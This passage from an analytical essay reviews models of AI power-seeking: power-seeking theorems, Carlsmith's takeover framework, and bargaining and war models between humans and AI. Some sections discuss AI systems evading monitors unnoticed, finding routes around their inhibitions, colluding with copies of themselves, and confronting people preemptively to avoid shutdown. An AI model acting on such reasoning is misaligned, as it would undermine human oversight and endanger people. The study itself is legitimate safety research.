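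He also challenges the theorem of Turner and colleagues by applying its reasoning to a different case. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by the symmetry argument most goals favour going there. Developers could then avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether it would accept shutdown.

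The absurd reading is surely right because, as with the car parks, having a thousand nearly identical options is worth almost nothing, however many goals strictly favour it. The possible futures of an agent that keeps running may differ much more in value. The pi calculator can end up with a thousand digits or a trillion, and the difference matters a great deal for its goal. Dreamland therefore undermines arguments based on the number of options, but not those based on how much the options differ in value.

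Thorstad adds that even a successful theorem about avoiding shutdown would not show that agents want to disempower people. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to save them. Turner and colleagues do conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that very patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

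### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties with a more general model. An agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. At each point, the agent has a set of *lotteries* it can bring about, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power when this set is larger in some sense.

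The agent maximises expected utility, and we know almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random under three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must give an equally likely utility function. The draw must not rule out any region of possible utility functions. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero.

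He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. When an agent chooses between more power and less, convergence is weak if it is at least as likely to choose more, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Each must hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets the conditions. His results depend on what "more power" means:

| Kind of power | The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
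|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and some extra ones | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery the other offers, with room to improve in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some extra ones | weak |
| Permuted interiority | a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, with room to improve in every direction | strict |

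With inclusion, an agent can always ignore the extra lotteries, so it never does worse, and for some utility functions one of the extras is the best option. With interiority, the agent can take its favourite lottery from the weaker position and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Every agent prefers the resulting lottery unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

Relabelling weakens the conclusions because the agent may care which outcomes it controls. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives a 1/3 chance of A and 1/2 of B, the other gives 1/6 of A and 2/3 of B, and both give 1/6 of C. Down contains a relabelled copy of up and an extra choice, so it has more power under permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up, because both lotteries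 give a lower chance of A, and an agent that prefers B to A goes down. The odds of going down are therefore even.

### Why no ranking covers every case

These four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could do better. With ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

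An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth prefers to rule one out, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from raising the probability of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to raise the probability of that outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind of agent, so any ranking that puts one position above the other will give the wrong prediction for one of these populations.

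This makes the claim that more capable agents want more power ambiguous about which kind of power they want. Agents that are easy to please gain most from skills that help them prevent disasters, while those that are hard to please gain most from skills that help them bring about rare results. Predicting which kind of power an agent will seek therefore requires some knowledge of its goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

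### Gallow's even odds

Gallow also assumes that we don't know what the agent wants, but he reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He assumes that we expect her to value every possible world equally, that the value she gives a world is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by any given amount, and that how much she values one world gives no information about how much she values another. He proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He concludes that we should not think her more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

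He does find three biases, including one towards keeping her present desires and one towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is often very good or very bad for her, while the value of an act with many possible results is an average over them and so is usually less extreme. When she has many options, the certain act is therefore more likely to be the best or the worst of them. The effect can be modest. In his example with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

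The remaining bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. This sounds like power-seeking, but Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that it isn't the same as self-preservation. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if she survives. If the game lasts at most ten rounds, she can plan to stop at once or after any number of pulls from one to ten, which makes eleven plans. Ten of them start with pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to have any of the plans, she is about 91% likely to start by risking her life.

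Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival mostly because they describe the outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes, with some idealisation, that an agent that stays alive and does nothing gets the same lottery over outcomes as it would by dying. An agent that survives can therefore still get that lottery, or it can choose others. Gallow lets his agent, Sia, care about how a result comes about, including whether she is alive to see it, so she might prefer dying to doing nothing, or the reverse. Gallow's description allows for more kinds of goal, but Tarsney's seems closer to most goals that developers would give a system, which are about the task rather than the system itself.

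A commenter on Gallow's draft also objects that comparing single plans is the wrong test. Any plan that begins by improving technology may be exactly as likely to beat a given rival plan as to lose to it, yet nearly all the *best* plans might begin that way. The commenter imagines an agent that edits a long list of numbers in steps of 0.01, or first acquires a technology that lets it edit them in steps of 0.1. This example is designed to remove two biases that Gallow had described earlier in the discussion. He had said that there are more plans that seek power but that they also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which bias was stronger.

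In a simplified version, the agent has 100 steps to move a single number from 0 to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. Without the technology it can move the number by at most 1, so it can reach 10% of targets. If it spends one step on the technology, it can move the number by up to 9.9 and reach 99% of them. The technology therefore helps with most goals, and the gain is large. But if all the targets lie between −1 and 1, the technology is unnecessary. It is also unnecessary for an agent skilled enough to move in steps of 0.1 from the start, because that agent can already reach every target. In this example, greater skill reduces both the share of goals the technology helps with and the size of the gain, unless the targets also move further away.

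### How much an agent would pay for power

Gallow also points out that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles if you give up nothing to get them. Tarsney replies that his results still have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to get it. Under interiority, every agent that cares about anything has this preference.

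The risk it will accept may be very small. Suppose an attempt either gets the agent the more powerful position or leaves it with a bad outcome. The largest chance of failure it will accept is:

(value of more power − value of present position) / (value of more power − value of bad outcome)

If an agent's present position is worth 0.5 and the bad outcome is worth 0, a position worth 0.501 justifies a risk of about 0.2%, and one worth 0.99 justifies a risk of about 49%. Convergence is absolute in both cases if the better position meets the interiority condition, so even the strongest of Tarsney's results doesn't determine how much risk is justified.

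Tarsney's argument about near-absolute power fills this gap, because such power is worth almost as much to any agent as the best possible outcome. He leaves the probabilities for future work, but we can calculate them in a simple case. Suppose a random goal gives each of very many outcomes an independent value, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that successfully attempts absolute power gets its favourite outcome, worth almost 1, and one that fails gets 0. If it makes no attempt, it can choose the best of *m* ordinary outcomes. It should make the attempt if the chance of success, *p*, is greater than the value of the best ordinary outcome, which is true for a share *p*<sup>*m*</sup> of random goals.

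| Chance of success | 1 ordinary outcome | 5 ordinary outcomes | 20 ordinary outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.001% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The bottom row supports Tarsney's claim. When success is nearly certain, most goals favour the attempt even if the agent has good alternatives. But "a good shot" has to mean a very high chance of success. Even at 90%, only about one goal in eight favours the attempt when the agent has twenty ordinary outcomes to choose from.

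Greater capability can raise an agent's chance of seizing power, which moves it down the table. It can also move the agent to the right, since a more skilled agent can usually do more without seizing anything. Going from a 50% chance and one ordinary outcome to a 90% chance and twenty ordinary outcomes cuts the share of agents that would try to seize power from 50% to 12%. If the chance rises to 99% instead, the share rises to 82%. The gain from power shrinks in both cases. With twenty ordinary outcomes, the best is worth about 0.95 on average, so absolute power adds only about 0.05. Even if success were certain, nearly two thirds of agents would not try if the attempt itself took away 0.05 of value.

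When many strong agents compete for control, each has a low chance of success. With ten equally matched agents, that chance is at most about one in ten, and it stays the same if they all become more skilled together. If the extra skill also gives them more ordinary outcomes to choose from, fewer of them will want to fight. The prize may also be smaller, because an agent that beat one rival would still face the others. So the table is consistent with Tarsney here too, except for agents with little to lose. For example, an agent whose best ordinary outcome is worth 0.05 should gamble on a 10% chance of control.

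Even if each agent is unlikely to try to gain power, it can be likely that at least one agent in a large group will. If each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of having a goal that favours an attempt, and their goals are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will try. Copies of one AI system are not independent in this way. If a hundred copies share the same goal and opportunities, the chance of any attempt is only 1%, but an attempt would probably involve all hundred.

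## When seizing power becomes the best available choice

An agent that would gain a lot from power may still do better by leaving it alone, while even a small gain may be enough reason to take power if nothing prevents it. To predict whether an agent will try to seize power, we have to compare the attempt with the best thing the agent could do instead. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes this comparison for an AI system that could try to take over the world. The same comparison works for smaller acts, such as stealing computing power or disabling an off switch.

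### Five factors and a threshold

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to move abroad and live under a false name. She thinks she has an even chance. Her decision depends on five things:

- how much she values her *best benign option*, which is to carry on with her job
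- her *ambition*, meaning how much she wants $10 million and a life on the run
- her *inhibition*, meaning how much she minds the lying and stealing
- her *chance of success*
- her *aversion to failure*, meaning how much she would hate the police to catch her.

Let *B* be the value of her best benign option, *S* the value of success after subtracting her inhibitions, *L* the value of failure and *p* her chance of success. The theft is the better choice when:

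*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *B*

Subtracting *L* from both sides and dividing by *S* − *L* gives the lowest chance of success that justifies the attempt:

*p* > (*B* − *L*) / (*S* − *L*)

Suppose the money is worth 1 to her and the lying and stealing subtract 0.1, so *S* is 0.9. Prison is worth 0 and her job is worth 0.6. The threshold is then 0.6/0.9, or about 67%. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.45, so she keeps her job.

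The theft is worth 0.09 to her if she is a poor hacker with a 10% chance of success and 0.81 if she is a brilliant one with a 90% chance, so she steals only if she is brilliant. The prize is the same in both cases, and a successful theft would leave her 0.3 better off than her job does.

But someone who can break into payment systems nine times out of ten can probably find better-paid work. If her skill also raises the value of her best job to 0.85, the threshold rises to 94%, above her 90% chance of success, and she stays honest. She steals only if her best job is worth less than 0.81, the value of the theft to her.

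Writing the same condition in terms of odds shows why a better job matters so much. Her odds of success have to exceed (*B* − *L*) / (*S* − *B*), the amount she would lose by failing divided by the amount she would gain by succeeding. With the original job, she needs odds better than 2 to 1. With the better one, she needs odds better than 17 to 1, and if her job were worth as much as a successful theft, no odds would be good enough.

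| Situation | *S* | *L* | *B* | Lowest chance that justifies the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Better job | 0.9 | 0 | 0.85 | 94% |
| Job she hates | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Stronger scruples | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 86% |
| Harsher punishment | 0.9 | −1 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Failure that nobody notices | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 25% |

### What capability does to each factor

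The reply based on capability mostly concerns *p*, and the example shows that a rise in *p* alone can reverse a choice. Greater capability can also affect the other factors, though not always in the same direction.

Greater skill raises *B* only if the agent benefits from that skill. The employee gets a better job because she can sell her skill and spend the wages on whatever she likes. An AI system that wants what its developers want also benefits, because every task it does well serves its own goals. But a system that secretly wants paperclips gets none by writing better software for its developers. One commenter on Carlsmith's framework expects such a system to value its best benign option at close to zero, since its values would hardly overlap with ours and we probably couldn't credibly promise it a share. Like the employee who hates her job, it would then make an attempt with an 11%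 chance of success, in its case to seize power.

Ambition depends on what the agent would control after taking power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of a flourishing kingdom that an attacker could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. The attacker might want the intact kingdom but have no use for the ruins. A more capable agent may be able to take power with less damage, which raises *S*.

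Capability can also reduce what an AI system loses by failing. If the employee tried to get into the payment system and failed, and nobody noticed, she could go back to work. An AI system that covers its tracks well could be in the same position. As the table shows, failing unnoticed can lower the threshold from 67% to 25%, so a monitoring system that stops every theft but never identifies the thief deters much less than one that does both.

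### Finding a way around an inhibition

An inhibition can fail to stop an agent if the gains are large enough to outweigh it, or if the agent finds a route to power that doesn't trigger it. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk rely mostly on the second possibility. For example, if developers give a system a firm rule against lying, it might find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying under the definition it has learned. It might also have a rule against killing but none against designing another system that kills.

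More capable agents know more routes to power. Suppose each route has a 95% chance of triggering one of the agent's inhibitions, independently of the other routes. An agent that knows ten routes has about a 40% chance that at least one triggers no inhibition, and for an agent that knows a hundred, the chance is over 99%.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. A rule against taking over blocks every route, while a rule against hacking blocks only the routes that involve hacking. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that developers with good control over a system's inhibitions could block most routes with a fairly short list, including inhibitions against lying, manipulating people, hacking, doing anything that people would object to at the time, and taking over. If so, the main difficulty is getting the system to adopt the rules as the developers intended them.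 A more capable system would better understand what they intended, which helps if it cares about the purpose of the rules but not if it cares only about the wording.

Developers can't solve the problem just by adding more inhibitions, because a system with too many is useless. An AI that runs a company has to compete, negotiate and acquire things, so it can't be averse to every kind of power. Inhibitions also may not last. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions an agent endorses from those it would remove if it could, as people would remove a phobia. A system that can alter itself or design its successor might be able to remove the second kind.

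Carlsmith also distinguishes having many routes to power from having an easy one. An easy route makes failure unlikely, so the agent can ignore *L*, while having many routes makes it likely that at least one avoids the agent's inhibitions. The two will often occur together, but an AI system with a single reliable route, such as a flaw in one data centre's security, could still refuse to use it because of its inhibitions.

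### Strength relative to the defences

The chance of success is not a property of the agent alone. The employee's 90% chance assumes that the company's security stays as it is while she improves. A simple way to model this is to suppose that an agent of strength *a* facing defences of strength *h* succeeds with probability:

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *h*)

An agent of strength 10 facing defences of 90 has a 10% chance of success. To reach 90% against the same defences, it would need a strength of 810, or 81 times as much. If the defences also become 81 times stronger, its chance is still 10%. We therefore can't work out *p* from an absolute measure of capability, such as the length of task a system can complete, without also knowing how strong the defences are.

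The classic arguments assume an AI system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have one if progress were very fast. Carlsmith guesses that such a system could easily break out of the best containment available in February 2025, when the essay appeared. By the time it existed, though, slightly weaker AI systems would have spent time improving cybersecurity and testing the monitoring, and rival projects would have strong systems of their own.

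Defences made of AI systems are only as reliable as those systems. Suppose 60 of the 90 units of defence come from other AI systems. If these change sides, the attacker's coalition has a strength of 70 against 30. Its chance of success is then 70%, just above the employee's original threshold.

However, coalition members with different goals have to divide what they win. If two systems split the world equally and value every unit of resources equally, half is worth 0.5 to each, or 0.4 after subtracting inhibitions of 0.1. An agent with a benign option worth 0.6 should therefore refuse to join, even if success is certain. Systems with the same goal don't have this problem, because each counts the whole prize as its own. An agent with a satiable goal might also be content with half, although it probably has a good benign option already. The most dangerous guards are therefore those that share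 a goal with the system they are guarding, such as copies of the same model.

### How much power is worth pursuing

So far the agent has had two options, but real agents can usually seek power in many ways and to many degrees. Thorstad therefore adds a third claim to Goal Realization (power would help agents achieve their goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue power). Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

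He illustrates the differences with money. He hopes his employer will pay him every month, so he pursues money to some degree. Far fewer people pursue it in ways that greatly harm others. Hardly anyone pursues control over all of humanity, which he attributes partly to the poor chances of success and partly to most people finding the idea unappealing.

Goal Realization requires only that success, before subtracting anything, be worth more than the benign option. Goal Pursuit requires that some way of gaining power be worthwhile overall. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires that a takeover be better than every other option, including more modest ways of gaining power.

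For example, suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.6. It could expand a lawful business, with a 95% chance of reaching 0.75 and a 5% chance of dropping to 0.5, which is worth about 0.74. It could also attempt a takeover, with an 80% chance of reaching 0.9 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, which is worth 0.72. The takeover is better than staying put, but expanding the business is better still. This agent seeks power but is not dangerous in Thorstad's sense. It would be if the takeover had a 90% chance of success, because the takeover would then be worth 0.81 and be its best option.

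Thorstad expects an agent's other goals to hold it back, as his own did in the bank-robbery example. He describes two ways this protection could fail. An agent might care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or it might value a feasible level of some other goal enough to outweigh even a strong concern for people. He calls the second "rapid swamping".

Greater skill can cause swamping, just as a faster algorithm could lead the agent computing pi to start stealing. If an agent counts the disempowerment of humanity as −100 and each unit of some project as 1, it will reject a takeover that would add 50 units, but will choose one if greater skill raises the gain to 150. But if complete success at the project is worth only 10, no amount of skill will make a takeover worthwhile.

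Thorstad thinks training is unlikely to produce failures this extreme, because capable systems understand what people want well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan. But refusing didn't require it to give anything up, so the test is only weak evidence of how averse it would be to carrying one out.

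### Trade instead of conquest

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues in the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI system's benign options will usually be better than critics of AI assume. An AI system that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. A war would be expensive and risky, and everyone whose goals it threatened would have a reason to resist, including other AI systems that don't care about people. He also doubts that AI systems would all be on one side, since a war could as easily be between two mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems.

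The argument depends on both *B* and *p*, since even an easy takeover is not worthwhile if compromise offers nearly as much. If the employee's job were worth 0.89, a successful theft would gain her only 0.01, so she would need 89-to-1 odds of success.

Barnett adds that people already live among others who don't share their values, and that violent takeovers would be much more common if different values were enough to cause them. The usual reply is that most people are about equally strong, so nobody can rob everyone else and get away with it. When groups have been unequal, stronger ones have taken from weaker ones. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) begins with the examples of Viking raids on coastal Europe and feudal lords who extracted tribute from serfs.

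Economists commonly argue that specialising is worthwhile even when one side is better at everything. Thompson applies this to a superintelligence that could produce zinc more efficiently than people can. It might still leave zinc production to them and use its own processing power for engineering problems that only it could solve. In Thompson's model, though, an AI this dominant takes part of the zinc as a tax instead of buying it, so it has a reason to keep people productive but not to pay them. The argument also assumes that people are the cheapest way to run the mines. An AI with cheap robots might gain more by taking the mines and running them itself.

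### Peace on worse terms

Inequality doesn't necessarily lead to war, because the weaker side can offer the stronger side a larger share. Goldstein explains this in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* with a model from international relations. Two sides dispute a pot of resources worth 1. A war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot and gives the winner the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning and *d* is 20%, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than a war.

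If an AI wins with probability *p*, it will accept any share above *p*(1 − *d*). The most that people can keep without a war is therefore:

1 − *p*(1 − *d*) = (1 − *p*) + *pd*

The first term on the right is people's chance of winning, and the second comes from the damage a war would do even if the AI won. When *p* is 95% and a war would destroy 20% of the pot, people can keep at most 24%. If a war would destroy only 2%, that maximum falls to about 7%. Goldstein thinks the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes vastly stronger, and compares the extreme case to people stepping on ant-hills.

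In this model, the AI's benign option improves as its threat becomes more credible. If its chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%, people have a reason to offer it much more, and a peaceful agreement can still be the best choice for both sides. The AI's gain from fighting can therefore stay small while the power it gets peacefully increases greatly.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) points out that bargaining protects each side only from doing worse than it would if the bargaining failed. Such an agreement can therefore be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to everyone and still leave people worse off than they were before AI existed.

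In Mohseni's model, people receive a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources when people support it with labour and infrastructure. With all the resources but no human help, it would produce only a fraction θ of what it could produce with them and full support. Cooperation gives it κ(1 − *x*) and going alone gives it κθ, so cooperation is better when:

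1 − *x* > θ

Whether seizing power is the AI's best choice depends on how well it can manage without people. Its productivity κ cancels out, just as an agent's skill at using resources did in the choice between working and gathering resources.

The share of resources people need depends on how much more productive AI makes those resources. If AI makes them ten times as productive, people need 10% of them to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about people could agree to leave them 10% as long as it would lose more than 10% of its output without them, assuming that share is also enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going. Once the AI can produce 95% as much alone, it would prefer to do without people, unless they can threaten to cause it losses.

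Suppose the AI needs no help at all. People then have to be able to destroy more than 10% of its potential output to secure a 10% share. If they can destroy 20 units and the AI could produce 100, they have enough leverage. If its potential output grows to 1,000, those 20 units are only 2%, which is too little. In arguing that people will lose their leverage, Mohseni assumes that AI systems become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable. Mohseni acknowledges that new kinds of human work might keep AI systems dependent. The share people need could also keep falling. If AI made their resources a hundred times as productive, they would need only 1%, and being able to destroy 2% would again be enough.

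People without leverage over an AI depend on it caring about them. Mohseni represents this as a weight between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on human welfare, with the rest on its own goal. If an AI needs nothing from people and can dictate terms, and a unit of resources is as productive for its goal as it is in human hands, it must put a weight of at least about 0.73 on human welfare to leave people as well off as they were. If the unit is a hundred times as productive for the AI's goal, the required weight is about 0.996. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two kinds of value, but under any measure the required weight rises as the AI becomes more productive, provided its goal is insatiable and its productivity grows faster than ours.

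### Why a stronger AI might leave people something

Thompson, who is more optimistic, considers a superintelligence that wants people's zinc but doesn't care about them. If a government can punish theft at a lower cost than the harm the theft does, the AI trades for the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of what they have. If people can't leave, the AI may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

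For example, suppose the AI can steal 100 units of zinc now and get only 10 in each later period, or tax 40 in every period. Taxing is better when the AI's discount factor, which measures its patience, is above 60/90, or about 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 units in total and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because backups let it live indefinitely. A long horizon makes this AI gentler, although it also gives agents more time to profit from acquiring power. But an AI system that expects its developers to replace it may have little to gain from later periods. If it has a 60% chance of still being in control next period, and its successor won't share its goals, its discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), and it takes everything at once.

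The result also depends on how much the AI can produce after robbing people. If it learns to run the mines itself and get 35 units a period instead of 10, it prefers taxing only if its discount factor is above 0.92. If it can get more than 40, it steals however patient it is. Thompson assumes that robbery always leaves the AI with less than it could have collected in tax, which is much the same as assuming that it still depends on people. Mohseni's model and Thompson's are therefore more alike than their conclusions suggest.

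Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one opportunity to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, leaving little to steal, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. A reasonably patient AI will pay. This works only if the AI can neither force people to produce nor put their land to better use. Thompson argues that even an AI that enslaved people would avoid gratuitous cruelty if it were patient, because healthy and educated slaves produce more.

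### When bargains break down

The two sides may fail to reach an agreement even when some agreement would be better for both than a war. Goldstein argues that this is unusually likely between people and AI systems, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, people think they have an 80% chance, and a war would destroy 20% of what is at stake. The AI will then demand at least 48% of the total and people will demand at least 64%. These demands add up to 112%, so no division satisfies both.

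An AI's rapid progress, and not just its strength, makes conflict likely. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war against people this year and will have a 90% chance next year. Each year's resources are worth 1, the winner of a war this year keeps both years' resources, and a war destroys 20% of the resources at stake. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.6, or 1.12, to people. If they wait, the AI will have no reason next year to leave them more than the 0.08 they could expect from fighting then. Even if the AI gives them everything this year, they will get only 1.08 in total, so they do better by attacking now. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 60%, people could expect 0.32 next year, and a peaceful agreement would be possible.

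An AI system that expects people to attack has less to lose by acting first. For the employee, a 30% chance that her company will dismiss her anyway, leaving her with 0, lowers the value of staying honest from 0.6 to 0.42 and the threshold from 67% to 47%. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this problem as a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI's net gain from confrontation is zero or more, conflict is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither side would regret given what the other does. In Goldstein's model, the sides avoid war because people can offer the AI a better deal, but this game doesn't include that option.

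Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping how fast they increase. Both would make it easier for the two sides to agree on *p* and to trust that it won't change much before they see the deal's benefits. Even then, some disputes would be hard to settle because the settlement itself would change *p*. An AI that agrees to an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do people who let it improve itself even a little.

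## Evidence from human work and the demand for computing power

The models and theorems so far rely on made-up numbers for how much skill changes what an agent wants. People and companies have become more productive over the past century, and economists have measured how their demand for capital, working time and computers changed. More skilled managers tend to control larger firms, but people in richer countries tend to work fewer hours. AI companies have increased their spending on computers while their algorithms have become more efficient.

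### Skilled managers and larger firms

Lucas's *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978) proposed the standard account of why skilled people end up controlling more resources. In its model, people differ in managerial talent, which determines who becomes a manager and how many workers and how much capital each manager controls. Talent raises the productivity of everything a manager supervises, but each additional worker or unit of capital helps less than the one before.

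Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, give a simplified version. A manager with talent *T* rents an amount of capital *K* at a price *r* and makes:

profit = *T* × *K*^(1 − α) − *rK*

The number α, between 0 and 1, is higher when the usefulness of each extra unit of capital falls faster as capital grows. The most profitable amount of capital is proportional to *T*^(1/α), so it rises faster than talent, *T*.

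For example, let α be 1/2 and *r* be 0.1. A manager with a talent of 1 rents 25 units of capital, produces 5, pays 2.5 in rent and keeps 2.5. A manager with a talent of 2 rents 100 units, produces 20, pays 10 and keeps 10. Doubling talent quadruples both the capital a manager controls and her profit.

Sherwin Rosen added in 1982 that hierarchies spread the effects of skill, because a decision at the top affects the work of everyone below. *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Hubbard and Garicano, 2016) tested this mechanism with confidential census data on US law firms, where senior lawyers (partners) supervise junior ones (associates). Between 1977 and 1992, earnings among lawyers became much more unequal, and the ratio of partners to associates changed in ways that fit the theory. But earnings were becoming more unequal across the whole US economy in this period, so the rise in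 inequality among lawyers is weak evidence on its own.

Lucas's model supports the claim that skill makes resources more productive, but it implies very little about how much managers value extra money. Because capital both costs and earns money, equally talented managers who prefer more money to less will choose the same amount of capital, even if some hardly care about the extra profit. A nearly satiated manager with a talent of 2 still rents 100 units, as long as doing so takes no effort and involves no risk. Her relative curvature would matter only if she had to give up something other than money, such as free time.

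The model also fits pay data poorly. It implies that a firm ten times as large pays its chief executive ten times as much. In practice, pay rises roughly with the cube root of firm size, so the larger firm pays only about 2.2 times as much.

Gabaix and Landier model firms of given sizes competing for executives. A better executive raises a firm's value by a larger percentage, which is worth more dollars in a larger firm, so the largest firms outbid the others for the best people. When they fit this model to US data, they find that talent hardly differs at the top. Replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016%, which is $160,000 for a $1 billion firm and $16 million for a $100 billion firm. Yet the best executive earns over 500% more than the 250th.

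Their estimates for large US firms between 1992 and 2004 support the assumption that an executive's effect is proportional to the size of the firm. Pay rose by about 0.37% for each 1% rise in the value of the executive's own firm, and by about 0.72% for each 1% rise in the value of the 250th-largest firm, their proxy for the market. If all firms grew by 1%, pay would therefore rise by about 1.1%, close to the 1% that proportionality implies. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later checked the years after the original study. When firm values fell 17% between 2007 and 2009, pay fell 28%, and when firm values rose 19% by 2011, pay rose 22%. Pay was then still about 12% below its 2007 level, although firm values had almost recovered.

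Some economists think chief executives' pay rose mainly because weak boards let them take too much. Gabaix and Landier accept that this happened in some firms, but doubt that it explains the general rise. Pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as did the value of large US companies. Taken literally, the theory would mean that the average chief executive was stealing about 80% of their pay.

Even if Gabaix and Landier's model is right, executives do not necessarily gain by making their firms larger. They point out that the market pays for talent, so an executive who buys another company without becoming more talented should not expect a raise. In their model, skilled people control a lot because owners want them to. Developers may similarly give more capable AI systems more computing power, larger budgets and other AI systems to supervise, because the systems can do more with these resources.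 An AI system's power could then grow with its capability even if the system never tried to gain power.

### Higher pay and shorter hours

Working hours are a better test of relative curvature, because workers give up time to earn money. If people valued every extra dollar equally, higher pay would lead them to work more. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) finds that hours have instead fallen, across countries and historically, by a little under 0.5% a year. At 0.45% a year, hours fall by just over a third in a century.

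The United States is an exception, since hours worked there have shown no clear trend since the Second World War. Over a longer period they fell there too, from an average of 28 a week per adult around 1900 to about 24 now. Boppart and Krusell show that hours can fall steadily without any change in preferences if the income effect of higher productivity slightly outweighs the substitution effect.

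A rough calculation shows how much curvature this requires. Suppose hourly pay grows by 2% a year and hours fall by 0.45%, so income grows by about 1.55%. If the last hour of work is always equally unpleasant, workers will be content with their hours only if the value of an extra dollar falls by about 2% a year, cancelling the rise in pay. Relative curvature is then about 2/1.55, or 1.3. If the unpleasantness of the last hour instead falls in proportion to hours, the figure is about 1.6. Both are above 1, the level at which extra skill stops raising the value of extra resources in the simplest version of the economic model.

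But people in this example take most of the gain as income. Over a century, their hourly pay rises about sevenfold and their income more than fourfold, so they consume far more while working fewer hours. An AI system with similar preferences might use less computing power as it improved and still have a much larger effect on the world.

Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018), in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, find that adults in poor countries work substantially more hours on average than adults in rich ones. This holds for men and women, and at every age and education level. In richer countries, a smaller share of adults work, and those who do work shorter hours. The study focuses on the 49 countries with the most comparable data (American Economic Association, *Why do people in high-income countries work less?*, 2018).

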